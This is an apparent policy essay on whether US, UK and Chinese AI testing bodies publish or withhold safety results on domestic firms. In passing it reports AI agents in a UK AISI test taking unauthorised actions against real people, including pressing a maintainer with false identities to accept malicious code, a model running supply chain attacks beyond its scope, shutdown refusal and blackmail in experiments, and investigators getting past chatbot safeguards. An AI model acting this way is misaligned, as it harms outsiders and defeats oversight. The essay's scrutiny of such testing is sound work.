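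Security also fails to explain why CAISI publishes on Chinese models and not on American ones. Whether a model is open-weight might explain the difference better. Anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, so a report on it reveals little that a determined attacker could not find out, whereas a report on an unreleased American model might reveal a lot. The recent Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, so a rule based on openness would produce almost the same pattern as a rule based on nationality.

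Whether officials would allow a full report on an American open-weight model would help to show if security explains the halt. CAISI has already used one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, as a comparison for DeepSeek. If officials allowed the report, their concern is probably about closed models. If they blocked it while allowing reports on Chinese open-weight models, it would be hard to believe that security was the whole reason.

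Budd accepted the security concerns but still wanted publication to resume "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers. He also praised CAISI for showing how Chinese models compare with American ones and for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The two CAISI reports he cited were both about DeepSeek. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), gave the purpose as maintaining "America's Competitive Edge".

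Budd asked for more openness, but part of his argument relies on the same national interest that creates the conflict. CAISI could satisfy that part by publishing reports only on Chinese models, as it did in July. His argument about helping researchers also applies to American models. His case would be more persuasive to foreign readers if he had also said that buyers need to know about unsafe American platforms.

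### When the government is at odds with a home firm

The White House moved against Anthropic by removing Burns, and the administration also imposed export controls on the firm's Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department formally made the export control decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a contest among people the president listens to, including Bessent, David Sacks and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

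CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the outcome. If so, the government took one of its most severe steps against an American developer without relying much on its own testers.

The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, so dislike of Anthropic can't explain everything. Not everyone in government wanted to punish Anthropic, and Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with the firm to restore access to its models. The government's interest in a home firm can depend on which official is prevailing at the time, so it is difficult for a foreign reader to correct for that interest.

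Two groups in the administration had reasons to dislike public reports. Security officials wanted a classified process that they controlled. Sacks and others who favoured light regulation warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow deployment. But OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power. It did not ask for the halt and may not have wanted it, so the halt is poor evidence of regulatory capture.

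A dispute also changes which results a government might want to hide. Officials at odds with Anthropic would have little reason to suppress a report that its model was dangerous, since that finding would support their export controls. They might be less keen to publish a report that its safeguards worked well. There is no evidence that CAISI withheld such a result, but assuming that every missing report on an American model contains bad news could be wrong in Anthropic's case.

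### What a missing report can tell a reader

Economists have a respectable argument, called unravelling, that silence means bad news. Suppose an institute wants to help a firm, has tested the firm's model and is free to publish, and everyone knows this. It would publish an excellent result, so readers will take silence to mean that the result was mediocre or worse. An institute with a mediocre result would then rather publish too, because readers will otherwise group the model with the worst ones. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade in turn, until only an institute with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by publishing.

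This works only if readers know that a result exists and that nothing except its content is holding it back. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the second condition. Suppose CAISI tests 100 American models and finds a serious problem in 30. If it wanted to protect the developers, it might withhold 27 of the 30 bad results and only 7 of the 70 good ones. Then 34 models have no report, and 27 of those have a serious problem. Silence has raised the chance of a problem from 30% to 79%. The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

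P(problem | silence) = P(silence | problem) × P(problem) / P(silence)

Now suppose that officials stop every report for reasons unrelated to the results. Of the 100 models without a report, 30 have a serious problem. The chance that any one of them does is still 30%, so a reader learns nothing about a model from the lack of a report.

Readers usually can't be sure which of these is happening. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance of a complete halt and a 20% chance that CAISI is choosing what to release, as in the first case. A model with a problem then has a 98% chance of going without a report (80% + 20% × 90%), and a model without one has an 82% chance (80% + 20% × 10%). Silence raises the chance of a problem only from 30% to about 34%, so readers can infer very little from it, even though they still give some weight to selective release.

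A missing report can be a warning even when officials have an innocent motive for withholding it. Security officials might honestly try to keep dangerous information from criminals, and so classify 27 of the 30 bad results but only 28 of the 70 good ones. Of the 55 models without a report, 27 would have a serious problem, or 49%. These officials are not trying to flatter a home firm, but the danger itself makes them more likely to classify a result. A missing report is evidence about a model only if the decision to withhold it depends on what the testers found.

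CAISI's silence about American models looks most like a complete halt. It covers every American developer, including one that the administration has been fighting, and it began before the June order. The lack of a report on GPT-5.5, for example, is therefore very weak evidence that the model did badly. It would be stronger evidence if CAISI began publishing reports on some American models but not others. The July reports show that officials can make exceptions, but both concern Chinese models, so readers can learn more from them about the government's preferences than about any American model.

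Developers' own documents offer a partial check. Transformer found that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered but none that CAISI discovered. CAISI may have found none, it may have reported some in confidence, or the firms may have left them out. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without seeing CAISI's results.

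In an earlier case, an unpublished report did contain bad news about an American model. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise run by NIST and the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards of systems that included Meta's Llama, which would give information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian or Gujarati. NIST never published the completed report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to *WIRED*, NIST wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too. Meta avoided an unwelcome government report, although protecting the company was not the reported motive.

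### A test by Congress's own auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published unfavourable findings about American models in the same month that the Associated Press reported on CAISI's silence. In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan terrorist attacks. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers did not know about the test.

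The investigators picked the four chatbots using survey and web traffic data, which left less room to choose convenient targets. They randomly assigned two to a scenario involving a bomb and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Each chatbot at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators bypassed the safeguards each time and obtained usable information from every chatbot in under 12 hours.

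GAO then consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander, and judged the plans "largely viable". However, one plan gave the wrong date for an event, and others had inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The investigators had assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside research and their own experience.

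GAO printed the developers' replies in its report. Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured how much the chatbots added to what someone could find without them. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its task. It also accepted that it had run too few trials to compare the chatbots. OpenAI gave its newer GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 responses and reported more refusals and safer answers, though GAO did not verify this.

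These are serious limits. The test shows that a determined user could get past the safeguards of four popular products in spring 2026, but not how much more dangerous the products made that user. CAISI's November draft is about measuring that increase. CAISI can also test models before release and with their safeguards reduced, which an investigator with an ordinary account can't do. For now, CAISI is publishing no results on American models despite its better access and methods, and the office that is publishing them has only the access of a member of the public.

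Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that the agency had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish, and that staying quiet would have been like "putting your head in the sand". GAO published its conclusions but left out the prompts, the methods of getting past the safeguards and the name of the chatbot behind each result, saying that such details could help others repeat the experiments.

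The drawback of withholding the names is that customers can't tell which chatbots gave help with a bomb. However, readers know which four GAO tested and that all four failed, so no developer can claim to have passed. A ranking would have meant little anyway, because GAO ran one trial for each chatbot and used different tasks. GAO's compromise is a useful answer to the security argument for CAISI's silence, because it shows that an agency can warn the public about a danger without explaining how to exploit it.

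GAO could do this partly because, unlike CAISI, it needed neither the developers' consent nor the administration's permission to publish. It is still exposed to political interests. Maggie Hassan, the Democratic senator who requested the work, wants AI safety legislation and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, so alarming results help her case. But GAO publicly conceded several of the developers' criticisms, and its report, dated 16 October, came out on 18 November, after the midterm elections.

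A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI a basis in law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. According to Transformer's sources, some lawmakers have discussed putting CAISI in the Department of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth could conflict with CAISI's safety work. Such a move would take CAISI out of the department most closely tied to American industry, but CAISI would still answer to the president, whose officials could again tell it to stop publishing. A legal duty to publish at least a summary of each completed test, with narrow exceptions for security, would address the halt more directly.

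## The British institute and the firms Britain wants to host

UK AISI has continued to report on American models while CAISI has not. The British government has reasons to be lenient towards OpenAI and Anthropic, even though both are American and Britain would not lose a national champion if either failed. It wants their investment, uses their products, and can test their new models only if they agree. It has a closer tie to Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company.

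### Deals that combine testing with growth

Until July 2026, UK AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also promoted the British technology industry. Ministers promised to "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake" in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the February 2025 DSIT press release that announced the institute's present name. An institute can raise confidence honestly by getting developers to fix their models, but reporting that a popular product is unsafe will lower it. Ministers also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so a lack of British findings on those subjects is not evidence that the models are sound.

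DSIT published an agreement with Anthropic on the same day, and agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind later that year.

| Firm | Date | Growth and public services | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | AI tools for government services, support for start-ups and universities | Continued research with UK AISI |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | AI for civil servants, a possible role in AI Growth Zones (areas set aside for data centres) | Possible information-sharing programme with UK AISI |
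| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Gemini for government departments, early use of its science tools by British researchers | "Priority technical access" for UK AISI |

The wording of Britain's agreements with AI firms ties testing to growth. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to study security risks and "mitigate these risks to enable the significant AI opportunities". DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) states its aim as forming partnerships that "accelerate AI-driven economic growth", and covers security in its last section. The introduction to DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) presents security work as a way to "safely capture the transformative benefits of AI".

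The agreements are voluntary and not legally binding. They neither make investment depend on a good test result nor set out a procedure for handling a bad one. Only the Google DeepMind agreement mentions conflicts of interest. In it, both sides state that they do not intend to do anything that could cause "an organisational conflict of interest in relation to any future procurements". That clause protects rival suppliers when the government buys software, but it does not cover an institute testing a firm while the rest of the government is trying to attract it.

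The government had a lot of investment to consider. In its press release on the Google DeepMind deal, DSIT (2025) claimed that a technology pact with the United States had helped secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain lists the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI alongside promoting the two countries' AI exports. The British government is also a customer. Anthropic announced that DSIT had chosen it to help build an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK, so a report of a serious fault in Claude could embarrass the government.

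UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces a research agreement that includes shared data and joint publications. Evaluators learn things from such work that they could not learn from outside, but it also means they have to criticise their co-authors' models.

Burnham kept these roles together when he broke up DSIT. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quotes Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, who thought the ministry had been too much in thrall to American technology firms. But the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) shows AI strategy, the adoption of AI in public services and UK AISI all moving to the Cabinet Office. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, as Raconteur notes, so one person speaks for both the testers and the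 industry.

### Adverse findings in 2026

Two reports on Anthropic and OpenAI that UK AISI published in 2026 are harsher than one would expect if these ties had made it lenient.

On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), evaluators had been comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack, in 122 runs with seven models. They had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the models access to the open internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused,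 and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These rates are a poor way to compare the two firms because the runs were not independent. One agent took most of the out-of-bounds actions in a single line of activity, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online.

UK AISI had its own reputation to protect because its test had exposed strangers to its AI agents. It published its own mistakes rather than putting all the blame on the models. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Staff had not set up live monitoring or told the agents to leave real people alone, and they had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. UK AISI also pointed out that some agents misbehaved even when they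 had the instructions they needed. It said it intended to have METR, an independent testing group, review the incident.

The September report was more awkward for OpenAI. In the system card, the technical document that accompanied GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had described the model as stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, in a simulation and with the model's cyber filters off. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Even when evaluators rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra occasionally completed an attack on simulated outside targets.

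Both sets of results may be right, because a model can behave better in ordinary work and worse in a difficult cyber test without its filters. In OpenAI's simulation, based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. UK AISI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra might have detected signs of a simulation and acted differently as a result. OpenAI described the findings in its system card but left them out of the launch announcement, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The separate British report, published on 28 September, made them much more visible.

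In December UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had expected to hold out against every model released in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that UK AISI disclosed a setup error that had given the models more access at the start than it intended.

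The public can take a high hacking score as a warning, but investors and military buyers can also take it as a sign that the model is powerful. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators had wondered whether reports of agents "going rogue" were a stunt to show off the developers' tools. That is hard to believe of the July incident, because a government body discovered and reported it. Few customers want an agent that attacks targets outside its instructions, so UK AISI's reports on the July incident and on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks are better evidence of the institute's independence than the December scores.

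### Reports on Google DeepMind

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is British. Google DeepMind is a better test of British favouritism, though an imperfect one, because the party to its agreement with the government is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. But the state's Sovereign AI Fund invests in domestic firms such as Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind.

UK AISI lists its posts with short summaries. The count below covers posts up to 26 October 2026, plus the December report. It includes only reports on how named models perform or behave.

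| Developer | Reports | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November 2024); Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (November 2025); Mythos Preview (April 2026); Mythos 5 (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | 4 | o1 (December 2024); GPT-5.5 (April 2026); GPT-6 Astra (September 2026); GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) |
| Anthropic and OpenAI together | 1 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
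| Chinese developers | 2 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 (July 2026); Kimi K3, with CAISI (July 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | None |

The list also has no report on a model from Meta, xAI or Microsoft, so Google is not the only developer missing. But IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* confirms that UK AISI gets early access to Google's models, and the institute has published nothing devoted to any of them.

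Chance alone is unlikely to explain why none of the planned reports on American models concerned Google DeepMind. There were seven, not counting the two reports on the July incident, which were prompted by an accident. If each of the seven had been equally likely to concern Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the chance that none concerned Google DeepMind would be (2/3)⁷, or about 6%.

They were probably not equally likely, though. UK AISI seems to write about models that set records. GPT-5.5, for example, was only the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated attacks. If Google's models were never the best at hacking, that alone would keep them off the list. Some reports also cover several models without naming them. An early one labelled them by colour, according to Longterm Wiki. In December 2025, DSIT reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives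 clearest picture yet* that the strength of safeguards varied across companies, but it did not name them. Leaving out the names helps whichever firm did worst, which may or may not be Google.

The evidence is therefore consistent with favouritism towards Google DeepMind but does not show it. A better test may come soon, because Narayan announced on 12 October 2026 that UK AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). If UK AISI publishes a report on it as detailed as the ones on GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, the gap will look much less suspicious.

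In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking commitments on safety testing and openness that it had made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. The letter concerned an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company released in March 2025 before publishing its safety information. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked the model. That reply leaves open whether the checks happened before release, which matters most for access because a later check comes too late to change what the public gets.

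UK AISI could have settled the matter by publishing the date it received Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its list of posts has none about that model. It was more open about Anthropic a year later, when its director told a parliamentary committee that it had not received Mythos 5.1, though this may only be because a committee was asking. Four months after the parliamentarians' letter, Google DeepMind promised the institute "priority technical access", but the agreement does not require access before a model's release.

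### How voluntary access creates pressure

A firm can influence UK AISI without making a threat. Evaluators need each new model early, with its filters off and with enough time to test it, and the developer decides all of this for every release. After a harsh report, it could send the next model late, leave the filters on, or send nothing, and evaluators know this when they write their reports. The firm has this influence whether or not the British government cares about its success, so an institute can face pressure even in a country with no leading AI firm of its own.

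After the July incident, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would review how it assesses testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It had good reason to do so, because its model had just gone beyond the bounds of two outside tests, one run by UK AISI and one by the security firm Irregular. But stricter conditions could also limit what UK AISI can measure, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had imposed them as a sensible precaution or to punish the institute.

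Refusing access hurts the developer too, because it loses free expert help in finding weaknesses and stands out if its rivals cooperate. A refusal might also prompt a law, since Narayan said in August that ministers could legislate if voluntary arrangements stopped working. That threat is still distant. When Narayan announced further plans in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

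In September 2026 the pressure came from the US government, whose Office of the National Cyber Director delivered the White House's request to withhold new models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* relays an American official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 within the United States. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this dispute as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

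Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, assured the parliamentary committee that the institute's "trusted relationships" still allowed it to test a range of important models, including GPT-6 Astra. An institute that relies on such relationships has to think about how each report will affect them. Even so, UK AISI published its unfavourable findings on GPT-6 Astra three days after Kelly's article, while its future access was in doubt. It already had those results, but publishing them risked its access to OpenAI's next model. This is the best evidence that UK AISI does not soften its findings to keep developers happy, although it is only one case and outsiders cannot see any findings it held back.

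Ministers then negotiated with the American government and the developers to retain access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the talks included a gathering of AI developers that the King held in Scotland. During such talks, ministers have a reason to want their testers to avoid controversy. Narayan was confident that UK AISI could test the latest models, but admitted that a country using someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

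A British law giving UK AISI the power to demand models would help against a reluctant firm but less against a foreign government, because a developer facing contradictory orders from London and Washington could keep its model off the British market.

### Who can review or delay a report

None of the three agreements between DSIT and the developers mentions publishing test results. They do not give a firm the right to read, correct or hold back a report, but they do not rule out such rights in the detailed testing arrangements.

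UK AISI told OpenAI about the July 2026 incident on 3 August, and both published their accounts the next day, which left OpenAI little time to argue over the wording. Developers hear about ordinary test results earlier. For example, OpenAI had the GPT-6 Astra findings in time to describe them in its system card before UK AISI published its own report. Advance notice lets a firm fix dangerous faults and correct errors, but it also lets the firm present bad news in its own words first.

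Ministers also see important findings early. UK AISI gave Burnham the Zero Energy results before he called on Monday 30 November for humans to keep control of AI, and it published them the next day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. 10 Downing Street disclosed in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that he had also asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks. On this occasion the prime minister wanted more publicity, but UK AISI now belongs to the department that supports him, and a prime minister could also ask it to delay publication. The government announced no safeguard against such requests when it moved the institute in July.

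The Zero Energy results came out about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, although UK AISI had tested a pre-release version. Until then, buyers had the model without the British findings. Writing and checking a report takes time, so the delay need not mean that anyone interfered, but outsiders have no public deadline against which to judge a longer delay.

### Budget and influence compared with CAISI

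Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls UK AISI the world's best-funded government body of its kind, while CAISI has $10 million a year. The ratio between the two budgets can differ considerably depending on what is counted. For example, the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds research on keeping AI under control, has £27 million (about $36 million), more than three times CAISI's annual budget. But partners supplied some of that money, and it pays for outside research rather than for testing models.

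UK AISI's results influence official advice in Britain. After the Zero Energy report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Internationally, the American institute is smaller but in one respect better placed, because its government can ask the leading developers to withhold their models from everyone else.

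Burnham wants Britain to act as an "honest broker" on AI. He plans to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. This gives his government a strong reason to keep the institute's reports honest. It also makes continued access more valuable to Britain, which gives American developers and the White House more bargaining power.

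## Chinese risk findings published without the models' names

UK AISI usually names the models it criticises. CAICT, the research academy under China's industry ministry, also publishes critical findings but usually doesn't say which model each one concerns.

### The July 2025 tests

In July 2025 CAICT published safety ratings for 15 models from three Chinese developers: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model "controllable" risk (the best class), three low risk, nine medium and two high. The political scientist Jeff Ding gives these figures in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of ChinAI, his newsletter of translations from Chinese.

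The tests covered models' ability to write code safely. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, the academy's staff turn fragments of real open-source software into risky tasks, then add tricks meant to get round a model's refusals. The collection has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages, with 13 methods of attack.

CAICT published the two high-risk models' scores on each test without naming the models. It also reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a 200% higher rate when testers tried to provoke it. CAICT did not give the starting rate, so the increase could have been from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

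CAICT does sometimes name models. With the payments company Ant Group, it reported that 6% of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories. Ant is an affiliate of Alibaba, whose models compete with DeepSeek's, though one case can't show that this rivalry influenced the decision to name R1. CAICT was already withholding names before the 2025 tests. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that CAICT published new results every quarter, more regularly than two other Chinese safety benchmarks, but did not publicly attribute scores to companies.

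### What a reader can work out

CAICT put 11 of the 15 models in its two worst classes, a result it would not have published if it only wanted to flatter Chinese developers. But all 15 models were Chinese, so outsiders can't check whether CAICT would have rated a foreign model worse on the same evidence.

Anonymity protects Alibaba the least, because it had the most models in the test. Only four models rated low risk or better, and Alibaba had nine, so readers can deduce that at least five of its models were rated medium or high risk. The four best could have included all four of Z.ai's models or both of DeepSeek's.

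The ratings are little help to someone choosing a model. With nothing else to go on, each of the 15 has a 2 in 15 chance (13%) of being high risk. Yet these developers' models can differ a lot, as Stanford's HELM AIR benchmark shows. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, reproduced its scores, on which 1 is the safest:

| Model | Developer | Average | System and operational risks |
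|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Grok-4 | xAI | 0.40 | 0.30 |

HELM AIR covers a much wider range of dangers than CAICT's code tests, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other, so readers can't infer from this table that CAICT's two high-risk models came from Z.ai and DeepSeek.

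The missing names matter more here than in GAO's report, where every chatbot failed. CAICT's ratings ranged from its best class to its worst, so readers can't tell which model received which rating.

An international agency could learn from CAICT's report that safety problems are common in Chinese coding models and decide to test more of them. It could not warn people who use the two high-risk models or check later whether the developers had fixed them. If CAICT shared the questions, the agency could rerun the tests on open-weight models, but it would not know what score CAICT had given each one. It also could not use the ratings to confirm or contradict CAISI's published findings, which name DeepSeek and Z.ai.

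Chinese developers seldom publish safety results for specific models themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released by 15 September 2026. It found published model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firms may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Still, CAICT's omission of model names matters more because readers often have no published results from the developer to consult.

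### The 2026 round

CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for tests in June and July 2026. The tests had expanded to cover smartphones, AI agents and the platforms on which firms develop models. Participation appears to be voluntary. SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules do not require developers to carry out or publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities, and CAICT recruits firms for some of its other assessments by asking them to apply through a QR code.

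CAICT said it would issue certificates and publicise the results. ChinAI's account of the announcement does not make clear whether the results would include the models' names, and no results from this round appear to have been published so far.

The certificates could lead to more models being named without making the results more informative, because firms will want to advertise a certificate but have good reason not to disclose a poor result. If CAICT had named only the four best models in 2025, the chance that any given one of the other 11 was high risk would have risen from 13% to 18%. Readers could work that out only if they knew which models had taken part. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a model without a certificate had failed or never entered.

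### Why CnAISDA does not test models

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the American and British institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, found that CnAISDA did not seem to have the structure for testing models. Its main job was to represent China in international discussions. It may therefore be unable to provide the named results that a foreign agency might expect.

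Singer and his co-authors saw advantages for the government in this arrangement. Because CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, including CAICT, officials did not have to choose one of them as the national authority. China could also join talks about dangerous AI without imposing binding safety requirements that might hold back its developers. Another member of the coalition, the China Center for Information Industry Development, belongs to the same ministry as CAICT and promotes industry. They suggested that it might have been included to balance the members most concerned with safety.

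Their study dates from June 2025, and there is no sign that CnAISDA has started testing since. CAICT's January 2026 report mentions the association only as the host of an event at the 2025 World AI Conference, and describes the testing as CAICT's own work with an industry alliance and more than 30 other organisations. CAICT had an interest in promoting its own programme, but it would be strange for a survey of AI safety work in China to leave out a new national testing body.

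Testing has therefore stayed with CnAISDA's members, and Singer and colleagues warn that the quality and nature of their evaluations are sometimes unclear. Some tests check for dangerous chemical advice, as British or American ones might, while others check for output that the government thinks harms China's image. A foreign agency would need to know which kind of test produced a rating before using it.

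### A laboratory that builds and evaluates models

Shanghai AI Laboratory, another member, develops the InternLM models and also evaluates other developers' models. Its conflict of interest differs from CAICT's because a developer can gain from a harsh report on any competitor, Chinese or foreign.

In 2025 the laboratory's researchers published an assessment of about 20 models. *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us*, an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, lists models from DeepSeek and Alibaba alongside ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The laboratory sorted models into green, yellow and red zones, where yellow meant that stronger precautions were needed. It put most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and could not rule out that most belonged there for biological and chemical risks. It also found that newly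 released models scored gradually worse on safety in areas including cyber attacks.

These verdicts do not differ by country. Clark noted instead that reasoning models were generally more capable than the rest and therefore less safe. This is evidence against crude favouritism, although a verdict on "most models" could hide lenient judgements of one or two. Clark's list includes none of the laboratory's own models, so the researchers did not have to grade their employer's work, but readers can't compare InternLM with its competitors.

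Clark concluded that China cares about the same risks as Western developers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about such claims, citing as an example the safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The two views are compatible, since Clark's best evidence is scientists' measurements and the pledge shows only what companies were willing to sign. CAICT, which drafted the pledge with the industry alliance, says that 18 companies had described their safety practices under it by July 2025, but descriptions of a firm's procedures can't replace test results for named models.

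### Protection or the price of participation

CAICT reported in January 2026 that every language model it tested produced made-up information in more than 10% of its outputs, and every model that also handles images or other media did so in more than 30%. The report doesn't name any of the models and gives no reason for omitting the names. CAICT may leave out names to protect Chinese firms, or because firms would otherwise refuse to take part.

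The same report names American models when describing bad behaviour. It cites OpenAI's o3 refusing to shut down in seven of 100 tests and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in 84% of runs of one experiment. Other organisations had already published those results under the models' names, so CAICT revealed nothing new by repeating them. Even so, withholding only the Chinese models' names is a form of selective publication, because a Chinese reader learns which American models misbehaved but not which Chinese ones did.

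CAICT also works closely with at least one of the firms it tests. Its staff and Alibaba researchers together wrote a safety benchmark, *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). CAICT and Alibaba Cloud also jointly own the copyright in *大模型安全研究报告* (2024), a report on the safety of large models. These ties make it more awkward for CAICT to criticise Alibaba publicly, as with UK AISI and Google DeepMind.

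The financial stakes have grown too. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the company's market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI. A "high risk" label on a Z.ai model would now matter to shareholders as well as customers.

On the other hand, CAICT appears to have no power to make firms join its tests, and Ding thinks its partnership with the industry alliance helps to bring them in. A firm may accept criticism in private that it would not accept in public, so anonymity could lead to more testing and more repairs than a named ranking that firms would not join.

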